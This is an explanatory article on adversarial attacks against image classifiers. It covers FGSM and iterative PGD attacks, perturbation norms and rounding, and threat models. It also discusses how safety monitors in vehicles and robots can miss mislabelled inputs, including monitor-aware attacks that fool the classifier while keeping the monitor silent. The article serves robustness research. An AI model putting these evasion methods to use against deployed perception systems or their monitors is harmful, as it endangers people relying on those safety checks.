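# Perturbation size, adversarial attack success on image classifiers, and the failure of downstream monitors

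## Classifiers, perturbations and monitors: the background

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training on labelled pictures sets the parameters of these operations, often many millions of numbers. An adversarial attack alters a picture, often by less than a person would notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such examples for deep neural networks in 2013.

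*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats adversarial attacks as a security concern and also as a worst-case test for systems that may never be attacked. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, while a deliberate search for it may well succeed.

In a car, a drone or a surgical robot, other software acts on the classifier's label, so a wrong label can cause an accident. Engineers therefore often add a monitor, which runs alongside the classifier and raises an alarm when an input or output looks untrustworthy. A wrong label is most dangerous when the monitor raises no alarm.

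### One image through the pipeline

A car's camera produces a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue values that are whole numbers from 0 to 255. A pre-processing step, the normaliser, rescales these values to small real numbers, which suit neural networks better. The network then computes a label. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) stresses that a working classifier consists of both the normaliser and the network, although most published attacks address the network alone.

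The monitor runs alongside the classifier and may examine the image, the values inside the network, the network's output or the signal of a second sensor. It typically computes a score from these and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The last component, the planner, decides what the car does. It acts on the classifier's label unless the monitor raises an alarm, in which case it uses a fallback. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that the usual fallback in complex systems is to return control to a human driver or to brake hard. Both carry risk, because a driver may need more time than the situation allows and an emergency stop on a motorway can cause a crash. A monitor that raises an alarm at every image would therefore be useless, even though it would never miss an error.

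### Logits, loss and gradient

The network's last layer but one produces a raw score for each class. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which engineers read as probabilities, and the class with the largest number becomes the label. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, with x for the image:

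F(x) = softmax(Z(x)), where Z(x) are the logits.

Suppose the logits for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "lamp post" are 4, 2 and 1. Softmax converts these to probabilities of roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. To change the label, an attacker has to make one of the other two logits larger than the logit for "pedestrian".

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. For classifiers the usual choice is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class:

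J(θ, x, y) = −log F(x)_y, where θ stands for the network's parameters.

In the example the loss is about 0.17. If the probability of "pedestrian" fell to 0.1, the loss would rise to 2.3.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is a list with one entry for each pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that value increases slightly and all the others stay as they are:

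∇ₓJ(θ, x, y).

Training also uses gradients, but it adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attack adjusts the pixels to raise the loss while the parameters stay fixed. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, takes little compute because it calculates the whole gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack, uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every pixel value by the same amount in the direction of that sign. This attack is untargeted if it accepts any wrong label, but an attacker can instead run a targeted attack, which lowers the loss for one particular wrong label.

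### How large is a perturbation?

Without a limit on the change, the attacker could replace the pedestrian with a picture of a lamp post. Most research therefore sets a limit, ε (epsilon), on the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′. The result depends on how one measures distance, and two measures are the most common.

The largest-change norm, written L∞, looks only at the pixel value that moved furthest:

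‖x′ − x‖∞ = max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|.

Under this norm every pixel value may move by up to ε, and any number of them may move at once. Perturbation size means this norm unless a source states otherwise. The Euclidean norm, L2, adds up the squares of all the changes and takes the root:

‖x′ − x‖₂ = √( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² ).

The two limits permit different attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white is a change of 1 under either norm, which is the largest possible L∞ change but a modest L2 one. If an attack changes all n values in an image by ε, the L2 size is ε√n. This grows with the image's resolution, so an L2 limit is hard to interpret without the image size. At an ε of 8/255, the L2 size is about 1.7 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and about 16 for one of 299 by 299.

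Neither norm captures what people see, and Carlini and Wagner decline to name a best one. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on perturbation size match real attackers poorly, since someone who paints over a road sign does not try to keep the pixel changes within a limit. They defend the limits because they are exactly defined and because a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A classifier that withstands attacks within the limits may still fail under those conditions.

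### Units, clipping and rounding

Papers state ε on different scales, and a reader who overlooks the scale can be wrong by a factor of 2 or 255. The table converts a change of 8 grey levels, where a grey level is one step on the camera's scale from 0 to 255. Bu and colleagues found the mean-subtracted scale and the two scales centred on zero in use for well-known networks. The last row is an illustration.

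| Scale of the input | Conversion from the camera value i | Size of 8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | i | 8 |
| 0 to 1 | i/255 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | i/255 − 0.5 | 0.031 |
| −1 to 1 | 2i/255 − 1 | 16/255 ≈ 0.063 |
| Mean subtracted | i − mean | 8 |
| Mean subtracted, then divided by a standard deviation of 0.25 | (i/255 − mean)/0.25 | ≈ 0.125 |

Subtracting a constant from pixel values doesn't alter the size of a change, but multiplying or dividing them does. In the field's best-known picture, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used an ε of 0.007. On a scale from 0 to 1, that would be almost two grey levels, but they explain that it matches the smallest step of an 8-bit image after their network's conversion to real numbers. The change was therefore one grey level on a wider scale. The attack library *Foolbox* (2017)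 divides every change by the width of the permitted range, so that sizes can be compared across input scales.

An altered image must also remain a valid image. If a pixel value is 250 and the attack adds 8, the result is 258, which exceeds the 8-bit maximum of 255. Clipping reduces it to 255, so the actual change is 5. Carlini and Wagner call the requirement that every value lie between 0 and 1 a "box constraint". Attacks that take many steps need a second kind of clipping, which keeps the total change to each value within ε. In either case, ε is the maximum change, and the actual change may be smaller.

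Saving an adversarial image can undo the attack, because most attacks compute with real numbers but a saved image stores only whole grey levels. Rounding to the nearest level shifts each value by up to half a level, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shift is small compared with a budget of 8/255, but it can exceed the whole perturbation when an attack looks for the smallest change that works. The classifier may then label the rounded image correctly. Bu and colleagues call this the discretization problem. They examined 35 published methods, including some that search for proofs of robustness, and concluded that 34 work with real-valued images and that 29 of those ignore rounding.

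An ε of 0.3 equals 76.5 grey levels, so a full step from a whole number ends between two levels. An ε that is a whole number of levels, such as 76/255, avoids this for one-step attacks such as FGSM. It does not help attacks that add random noise or use a general-purpose optimiser, because their steps have no fixed size. Carlini and Wagner round first and, if rounding has spoilt the attack, search the neighbouring whole-number images by changing one value at a time.

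### What the attacker knows

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, holds that attack success rates are meaningful only under a stated threat model, which is a list of assumptions about what the attacker wants, can do and knows. The perturbation limit ε covers what the attacker can do. The threat model must separately state what the attacker knows about the classifier and, if the system has a monitor, about the monitor.

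Attackers differ in what they know about the classifier. A white-box attacker has the network's parameters and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs, which may be full probabilities or just the label. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses the same terms for language models and adds "gray-box" for partial knowledge and "no-box" for an attacker with neither knowledge nor direct access. The boundaries vary between papers. Bu and colleagues, for instance, call an attack grey-box once the attacker knows the normaliser.

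An attacker without access to the gradient can still succeed, though the attack is harder. They can train a substitute network and attack that, because adversarial examples that fool one network often fool others. They can also estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly different images and comparing the outputs, or search by trial and error without a gradient. Because of these methods, and because secrets leak, Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the system. A classifier that is robust against a white-box attacker is also robust against a black-box attacker under the same perturbation limit, but not necessarily the reverse.

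A classifier-only attack raises the classifier's loss and ignores any monitor. A monitor-aware attack looks for an image that the classifier mislabels and whose monitor score doesn't cross the alarm threshold. Older papers use other names for these attacks. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) follows a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner in distinguishing attackers with zero, perfect and limited knowledge of the detector. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the detection scheme but not its parameters. Another survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), calls an attacker "static" if they have access only to the classifier and "dynamic" if they have access to both the classifier and the detector.

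Knowledge of the classifier and knowledge of the monitor are independent. An attacker may know every parameter of the classifier without knowing that a monitor exists, and many published tests of monitors assume this. The term "white-box" in a paper's title or abstract therefore doesn't establish whether the attack was monitor-aware. Carlini and colleagues consider passing a test against an attacker who is unaware of the defence a bare minimum that doesn't show how well the defence will withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

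### Two separate questions

A classifier's error under the best possible attack can never fall as ε grows, because every image within a small limit also lies within a larger one. This does not determine how steeply the error rises or where it levels off. Researchers usually cannot compute the best possible attack exactly, so they approximate it with particular algorithms, and a weak algorithm makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

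Whether the monitor fails on the same images as the classifier depends on how it computes its score. Ferreira and colleagues consider adversarial inputs likely to fool monitors built for general use. But a classifier-only attack works by making a wrong logit the largest, whereas the monitor misses the error when its own score stays below a threshold. If that score relies on the classifier's confidence, the monitor may miss a confidently wrong answer. If the monitor checks the image for unusual pixel patterns, it may detect the perturbation, and more readily as ε grows. A laser scanner that checks the distance to an obstacle is unaffected by altered camera pixels.

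Many monitors flag inputs that differ from the training data rather than detecting errors, but a classifier can label an unusual image correctly and an ordinary one wrongly. Lin and Dutta (2025) similarly point out in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* that an unfamiliar input need not lead to a safety violation, such as a collision.

Simple counting shows how little the classifier's error rate settles. Take 100 attacked images, with the classifier wrong on 60 and the monitor silent on 40. The undetected errors could number anything from 0 to 40, depending on how far the two groups overlap. In general, if e is the classifier's error rate and m the monitor's miss rate, both as shares of the same attacked images, the share u of undetected errors satisfies

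max(0, e + m − 1) ≤ u ≤ min(e, m).

If the attack becomes stronger and the classifier errs on all 100 images, the range narrows to a single value, u = m. The danger then depends entirely on the miss rate, which could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

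## How the fast gradient sign method turns perturbation size into errors

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM in 2014, when the known way of making adversarial examples needed an expensive optimisation for every image. FGSM computes the altered image x′ in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The attack takes the sign of each entry in the gradient (+1, −1 or 0), multiplies it by ε and adds the result to the matching pixel. Suppose three pixels have the values 0.40, 0.70 and 0.98, their gradient entries are 0.003, −0.8 and 0.05, and ε is 0.03. The new values are 0.43, 0.67 and 1.01, and clipping reduces the last one to 1. The attack changes the first two pixels by 0.03 each, even though the first affects the loss far less than the second.

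The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each gradient entry because the L∞ limit lets every pixel change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. If pixel i changes by ηᵢ and the loss gradient at that pixel is gᵢ, a small perturbation changes the loss by about Σ gᵢηᵢ. Each term is largest when ηᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ), which gives a total of ε Σ|gᵢ|. An L2 limit instead restricts the combined size of the changes, and the small step that increases the loss most is then proportional to the gradient itself.

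The sum Σ gᵢηᵢ approximates the change in loss by assuming that the gradient is constant around the image. FGSM is therefore close to the best possible attack when ε is small, but may be far from the best when ε is large.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two classes, there is no approximation. Such a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds everything up:

s = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b.

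A positive score s means one class and a negative score the other. The gradient of the score is the list of weights, whatever the image. To push a positive score down, the attack subtracts ε from every pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to every pixel with a negative weight. The score falls by

ε Σ|wᵢ| = ε · m · n,

where n is the number of pixels and m the mean absolute weight. Goodfellow and colleagues drew their main argument from this product. The largest change to any pixel stays at ε however many pixels the image has, but the change in the score grows with n. Many changes that are individually too small to notice can add up to a large one.

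For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, n is 784. If the mean absolute weight is 0.02, the absolute weights add up to 15.68. If the image has a score of 2.0, its label changes once ε exceeds 2.0/15.68, which is about 0.13.

If the signs are random instead and every pixel still moves by 0.13, the contributions mostly cancel. When all weights have the same absolute size, the score typically moves by ε · 0.02 · √784, or about 0.07, so the attack moves the score 28 times as far as noise of the same size. Noise would have to move the score by 28 standard deviations to change the label.

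With the same mean weight, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would have a threshold of about 0.0007, or a sixth of a grey level. Classifiers with more inputs may have weights of a different size, so this figure illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict any real network's threshold.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on MNIST, a standard dataset of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images attacked at ε = 0.25.

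They then proposed that deep networks fail for the same reason. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive values on unchanged and set negative values to zero. Around any given image, such a network is exactly linear until a unit switches on or off. Engineers favour these units because this linearity makes training easier, but according to this explanation it also makes the networks easy to attack.

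Experiments on trained networks confirm that adversarial perturbations cause errors at much smaller sizes than random ones do. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to separate pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A gradient-based attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations with sizes up to a fixed multiple of the successful attack's L2 size. When the limit was twice the attack's size, at least one of the 2,000 perturbations changed the label for 0.17% of the images. This share rose to 2.6% at five times the attack's size and 41% at ten times.

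The last figure is much higher than a linear approximation implies. With 3,072 pixel values and a flat boundary between the classes, 2,000 draws at ten times the size should almost never succeed. Either the boundary bends at that distance, or the attack had not found the smallest perturbation.

Random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network with random changes of +ε or −ε to each pixel and another with uniform noise up to ε. FGSM still caused error rates of 86.2% on the first network and 90.4% on the second, compared with 89.4% on a network trained without noise.

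### Every image has its own threshold

In the worked example, a score of 2.0 gave a threshold of 0.13. An image with a score of 0.5 would fail at about 0.03, and one with a score of 5 would not fail until 0.32. At any ε, the attack succeeds on exactly the images whose threshold is at most ε. The success curve is therefore the cumulative distribution of the thresholds, and its slope at a given ε shows how many images have thresholds near it.

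Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define robust accuracy in this way:

robust accuracy at ε = share of images whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε.

An image the classifier gets wrong without an attack has a threshold of zero. Real attacks can only find an upper bound on the smallest perturbation, so a measured curve may lie above the true one.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) checked this equivalence in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. For a range of networks, they used a minimum-norm attack to estimate the threshold of each of the 10,000 test images, then calculated the share of correctly classified images with thresholds above 8/255. Separately, they measured robust accuracy at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The two figures differed by 1.3 points on average for CIFAR-10 and by 0.48 for CIFAR-100, a similar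 collection with 100 classes.

A threshold depends on both the image and the network. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) computed thresholds for 12 MNIST networks with a verifier, a program that can prove that no change within a given ε alters the label. They ranked the images by threshold for each network and compared the rankings. On test images, the average rank correlation between networks was 0.39, where 1 would mean identical rankings. So some digits are fragile for most networks, but an image that one network mislabels after a tiny change may keep its correct label on another network after a much larger change.

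FGSM fits this description only roughly, because it always takes the full step. It may fool a network at ε = 0.1 but overshoot at 0.2, where the network classifies the image correctly again. Attacks with many small steps reduce this problem but don't always remove it. In an extreme case, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks classifiers of ballot images, reports a robust accuracy of 0 for one network at ε = 64/255 and 0.453 at 255/255. The error under the best possible attack can never fall as ε grows, so the higher accuracy at 255/255 means the attack was weak.

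### Why errors grow almost linearly at first

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) examined the start of the curve, where perturbations are small. They measured adversarial error, which is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy under attack, so every curve starts at zero. They found nearly the same shape across very different networks and offered an explanation in terms of logits.

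If the logits change linearly with ε, the threshold for a given rival class is the gap between its logit and the largest one, divided by the rate at which the attack closes that gap:

threshold ≈ (largest logit − rival logit) / (closing rate).

When a classifier gives three classes logits of 4, 2 and 1, the top class leads the runner-up by 2. If the attack closes this gap by 0.5 for each grey level, the label changes after 4 grey levels. The third class trails by 3, so its gap would have to close faster for it to overtake first. Cubuk and colleagues found that the runner-up overtook first in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with ε below 50 grey levels.

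The gap between the top two logits closes at a different rate for each image, but the derivation uses the average rate over the dataset, r. The share of images misclassified at perturbation size ε then equals the share whose top two logits start within rε of each other, so the error rate at small ε depends on how common very small gaps are.

To answer it, they treated the logits as independent random draws from one distribution. Under this assumption the density of the gap between the two largest draws approaches a positive constant as the gap approaches zero. Gaps between 0 and 0.1 are then about as common as gaps between 0.1 and 0.2, and doubling a small ε doubles the number of errors:

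adversarial error ≈ C · r · ε, where C is the density of gaps near zero.

The third-largest logit is close to the largest much less often than the second-largest is, because the second-largest must then lie between them. When the gap between the largest and third-largest logits is small, its probability density is proportional to the gap. For the j-th largest logit, the density is proportional to the gap raised to the power j − 2.

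Logits in a trained network aren't independent, and Cubuk and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence isn't obviously valid. To support the assumption, they compared the logit gaps of NASNet-A, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, with the gaps in 5 million sets of ten random numbers. The two distributions had essentially the same form near zero. Training evidently raises the correct logit enough on most images for good accuracy, but leaves some images with very small gaps.

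They conclude that adversarial examples are common because small gaps are common, and that neither the depth of the network nor the number of pixels accounts for this. This conflicts with Goodfellow and colleagues' view, but the formula is consistent with both. The number of pixels can affect how quickly an attack closes a gap, while the distribution of gaps determines how many images fail first.

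Cubuk and colleagues used the gap to predict the threshold of each image in the MNIST test set, and the predictions closely matched the actual thresholds where those were small. Ngnawé and colleagues tested the relation on networks trained to resist attacks. The gap was a good guide to an image's estimated threshold for most of these networks, with a rank correlation that reached 0.86. Two CIFAR-10 networks had much weaker correlations, so averaging the closing rates doesn't work for every network.

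Cubuk and colleagues also tried to widen the gaps by adding a term to the training loss that rewards confident outputs. The resulting MNIST networks had fewer small gaps and withstood white-box attacks better, but the exponents near zero stayed the same. Black-box attacks worked about as well as before, which suggests that some of the gain came from gradients that had become less useful to the attacker. A wider gap gives no protection by itself, because multiplying every logit by ten multiplies both the gaps and the rate at which they close by ten, leaving the thresholds unchanged.

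### The fitted power laws

Cubuk and colleagues fitted their measurements with a power law,

adversarial error ≈ A · ε^B.

When the exponent B is 1, the error is proportional to ε. Doubling ε multiplies the error by about 1.9 when B = 0.9 and by about 2.5 when B = 1.3. The table gives the values of B for small ε.

| Networks | Attack | Exponent B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet networks, some trained on adversarial examples | FGSM | 0.9 to 1.1 |
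| MNIST: linear, fully connected and convolutional | FGSM | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10: a 32-layer residual network | FGSM | 0.99 |
| MNIST with randomly shuffled labels | FGSM | 1.2 |
| MNIST: fully connected | FGSM with an L2 limit | 1.1 |
| MNIST: fully connected | PGD, 20 steps | 1.3 |
| ImageNet networks | Least-likely class, one step | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks | Least-likely class, one step | 1.8 to 2.5 |

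The ImageNet group included several generations of the Inception and ResNet designs, and NASNet-A. For MNIST, thousands of architectures were sampled at random, with one to four hidden layers and 30 to 2,000 units in the fully connected networks. The network trained on shuffled labels had memorised labels unrelated to the digits, yet it followed almost the same curve on its training images, so the curve's shape can't depend on the network having learned anything useful about digits.

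The least-likely-class attack is a targeted version of FGSM. It lowers the loss for the class that the network considers least probable, y_LL:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y_LL)).

With an exponent near 2, halving a small ε cuts the errors to about a quarter. The argument about gaps applies to attacks that in effect raise the score of the runner-up class, as FGSM and PGD do. An attack that aims at the least likely class doesn't raise that score directly, so the choice of attack can change the shape of the curve even among attacks of the same size.

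The networks share only the exponent. The factor A depends on each network's gaps and closing rates, and it determines how many images fail. At ε = 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 255, the ImageNet networks' adversarial errors ranged from 10% to 25%. NASNet-A, which had no adversarial training, had a lower error at this size than two networks trained on single-step adversarial examples. Such training helped for perturbations between 0.2 and 32 grey levels and made little difference below 0.2.

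### Less than one grey level

The ImageNet fits hold only below ε = 0.2 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, which is a fifth of a grey level, or about 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rounding such a small perturbation to 8 bits returns every pixel to its original value and removes the attack. The smallest perturbation left after rounding is one grey level, five times the upper end of the fit.

In this range, the power law applies to an attacker who can feed real numbers directly into the network. It also shows how many ordinary photographs lie extremely close to a boundary between classes. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than the precision of its data, but the ImageNet networks responded to such changes on at least one image in ten.

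For CIFAR-10, the fit extends to ε = 1, which is the smallest change an image file can store. Networks that label every pixel of a scene have similar thresholds. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) puts the limit at 0.25/255 for an ordinarily trained network and 0.5/255 for two adversarially trained ones. It calls the difference practically insignificant because both limits are smaller than one step in colour value.

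### The plateau

The error rate cannot stay proportional to ε for long. An error rate of 10% to 25% at 0.2 grey levels would grow to between 50% and 125% at one grey level, and no error rate can exceed 100%. Cubuk and colleagues found that the error rate levels off at larger ε. They suspect that a different mechanism governs errors there.

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites measurements on ImageNet in which FGSM produced an error rate of around 63% to 69% for ε between 2 and 32. A sixteenfold increase in the permitted change thus made a difference of only about six points. These error rates include images that the network got wrong without an attack, so FGSM caused only some of the errors.

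The network still classified about a third of the images correctly even at 32 grey levels, but this doesn't mean it is robust on them. FGSM uses the gradient at the original image, which may no longer point towards an error after a long step. PGD, which recomputes the gradient after each small step, often succeeds where FGSM fails.

An attacker on an ImageNet classifier that reads 8-bit files can't make perturbations small enough to fall on the near-linear part of the FGSM curve, so even the smallest ones fall on the bend or the plateau. A test that compares FGSM at 8 and 16 grey levels may show almost no difference in error rate, although the visible distortion has doubled.

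### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested small, undefended networks and reported each one's error rate at a single perturbation size rather than across a range. The table gives the error rate under FGSM and the average confidence, which is the probability the network assigned to its answer.

| Dataset | Network | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Shallow softmax (linear) | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
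| MNIST | Maxout | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, preprocessed | Convolutional maxout | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, so these networks are also piecewise linear. The MNIST value of 0.25 equals about 64 grey levels, which would be very large for a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it on the grounds that each MNIST pixel roughly encodes ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. The CIFAR-10 value applies after preprocessing that gave the data a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it isn't comparable with 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

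The high confidence fits the linear account. Once the attack has pushed an image past its threshold, increasing ε further keeps raising the wrong class's score. In the worked example, an ε of 0.25 would take the score from 2.0 to −1.9. A logistic regression would give the right class a probability of 88% before the attack and the wrong class 87% after it.

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a larger maxout network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images. Its error rate under FGSM fell to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the images it still misclassified was 81.4%.

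### A curve that readers can reproduce

*Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial on the website of the machine-learning library PyTorch, includes complete code for an FGSM sweep on MNIST. The code attacks a small convolutional network at seven values of ε. The network expects normalised inputs, so the code converts each image back to the 0-to-1 scale, adds the perturbation, clips the result and normalises it again. The code doesn't attack digits that the network already mislabels, but it counts them as errors at every ε.

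| ε | Grey levels | Accuracy | Further images lost, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.73% | – |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 96.30% | 243 |
| 0.10 | 25.5 | 90.59% | 571 |
| 0.15 | 38.25 | 77.93% | 1,266 |
| 0.20 | 51 | 55.79% | 2,214 |
| 0.25 | 63.75 | 32.54% | 2,325 |
| 0.30 | 76.5 | 16.54% | 1,600 |

The last column approximates the distribution of thresholds. Few digits fail below 0.05, most fail between 0.15 and 0.30, and the median threshold is about 0.21. According to Inkawhich, the perturbation starts to be evident at 0.15, and people can still identify the digits at 0.30.

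For readers who run the code, the printed accuracies are a better guide than the accompanying text. The text reports an accuracy loss of about 4% at a perturbation size of 0.05 and of 25% between 0.15 and 0.20, but the losses in the printed run are 2.4 and 22 points. The text also says accuracy falls to random (10% for ten classes) between 0.25 and 0.30, but the printed accuracy at 0.30 is still 16.5%. The text may describe an earlier run.

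Clipping has an unusually strong effect on MNIST because most of its pixels are fully black or fully white and can change in only one direction. If the attack's signs were evenly split, clipping would cancel about half of the changes, and the threshold in the linear example would rise from 0.13 to about 0.26.

The sweep doesn't show an initial linear rise in error. Adversarial error rises from 2.4% to 8.1% between 0.05 and 0.10, an exponent of about 1.7, and the exponent is about 2.3 between 0.10 and 0.15. Cubuk and colleagues found exponents of 0.9 to 1.2 for MNIST networks under FGSM, but at small ε, and a first step of nearly 13 grey levels may be too coarse to show the linear part of the curve. Adding values such as 0.002, 0.005 and 0.01 to the list in the code would test this, although a network this accurate would misclassify only a handful of additional digits at each.

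### Does the power law hold up?

The thresholds that Bosman and colleagues computed provide a more recent test that doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. For 11 of their 12 MNIST networks, the thresholds were compatible with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the threshold follows a bell curve. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) had instead tested whether approximate thresholds followed a normal distribution, and 25 networks passed while 9 failed.

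These distributions imply different shapes for the curve near ε = 0. A normal distribution has a positive density at zero, so its curve starts out linear. The density of a log-normal distribution falls to zero faster than any power of ε, so its curve starts flatter than any power law. If thresholds were log-normal all the way to zero, the account by Cubuk and colleagues would be wrong for these networks at the smallest ε.

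The data are too limited to settle that. Bosman and colleagues used about 100 images per network and tested perturbation sizes from 0.001 upward in steps of 0.002. So few images can't show much about the rarest, smallest thresholds, and a test's failure to reject a distribution doesn't prove that the thresholds follow it.

Two of the networks give conflicting evidence about the power law. On training images, one lost 7% of its correct answers at ε = 0.012 and 34% at 0.04, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.3 and agrees with the power law. The other lost none at 0.012 and 51% at 0.04. A straight line from the origin to the 51% loss would give a loss of about 15% at 0.012, so if this network's losses start out linear, they must do so only at smaller ε or involve very few images.

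The log-normal shape isn't general either. Most of the adversarially trained networks that Bosman and colleagues examined did not follow it, and the convolutional ones generally didn't either. On CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, complete verification took too much computing time to yield dependable distributions. The grid for those datasets also had steps of a full grey level, too coarse to resolve the range below 0.2 grey levels in which Cubuk and colleagues fitted their ImageNet curves.

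## Iterative attacks and models trained to resist them

An iterative attack replaces FGSM's single step of ε with many small steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y)) ).

Here α is the length of one step. After every step, Clip enforces the limit ε and the range from 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one grey level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. This gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16, a few more than are needed to reach the limit.

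Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same loop as the basic iterative method. *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Podder and Ghosh, 2024) identifies PGD's random starting point as the difference. An attacker can run PGD several times on one image, and only one of the runs has to succeed. The projection step returns the perturbation to the permitted range, either by clipping each pixel separately under an L∞ limit or by shrinking the whole perturbation until its length is ε under an L2 limit.

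### Why small steps succeed at a smaller ε

Suppose an attacker may change two pixel values, by u and v, and the correct logit exceeds its closest rival by

gap = 1 − 8u + 2v − 10 · max(0, 3u + v − 0.08).

The last term comes from a rectified linear unit, which stays off until 3u + v exceeds 0.08. At the original image the unit is off, so the gap shrinks when u rises and v falls. FGSM therefore moves in one step to u = ε and v = −ε. At ε = 0.045 the gap is still 0.45 and the label stays correct. FGSM needs an ε of more than 0.06 to change the label.

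With steps of 0.005, an iterative attack reaches the same point after nine steps. The unit is now on, which reverses the effect of v, so raising v shrinks the gap. The attack keeps u at its limit and raises v. Twelve steps later, v is 0.015, the gap is negative and the label is wrong. This works with an ε only slightly above 0.04, about two-thirds of what FGSM needs. A real network has thousands of such units, and the signs of the gradient can change many times during an attack.

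### Overshoot

A straight step can also pass through a region where the classifier is wrong and come out the other side. Suppose the gap along the FGSM direction starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 for every 0.01 of step length until 0.08, where another unit switches on, after which the gap rises by 0.15 for every 0.01. The gap is then negative between 0.05 and 0.12. FGSM succeeds at ε = 0.10 and fails at ε = 0.15, although the image that fooled the classifier at 0.10 is still within the larger limit.

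An iterative attack with steps of 0.01 would enter the region of error on its sixth step. Later steps can leave that region, so a program that returns only the final image can miss the error. Storing the first successful image prevents this.

### The ImageNet sweeps of 2016

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet network, on all 50,000 validation images with ε between 2 and 128 grey levels. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest ε. Accuracy then stayed roughly level until about ε = 32, after which it slowly fell to almost zero at 128. They suggest that this last fall happens because such strong noise destroys the content of the image, which people can't recognise either. The basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM did for ε below 48, but stopped improving above that.

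They also repeated the least-likely-class step many times, partly because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives figures for all four attacks on ordinarily trained Inception v3 networks. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with ε in grey levels. The FGSM row comes from a network with a shorter training run.

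| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8 | 40.7 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.7 |
| Least-likely class, one step | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Basic iterative | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Least-likely class, iterative | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

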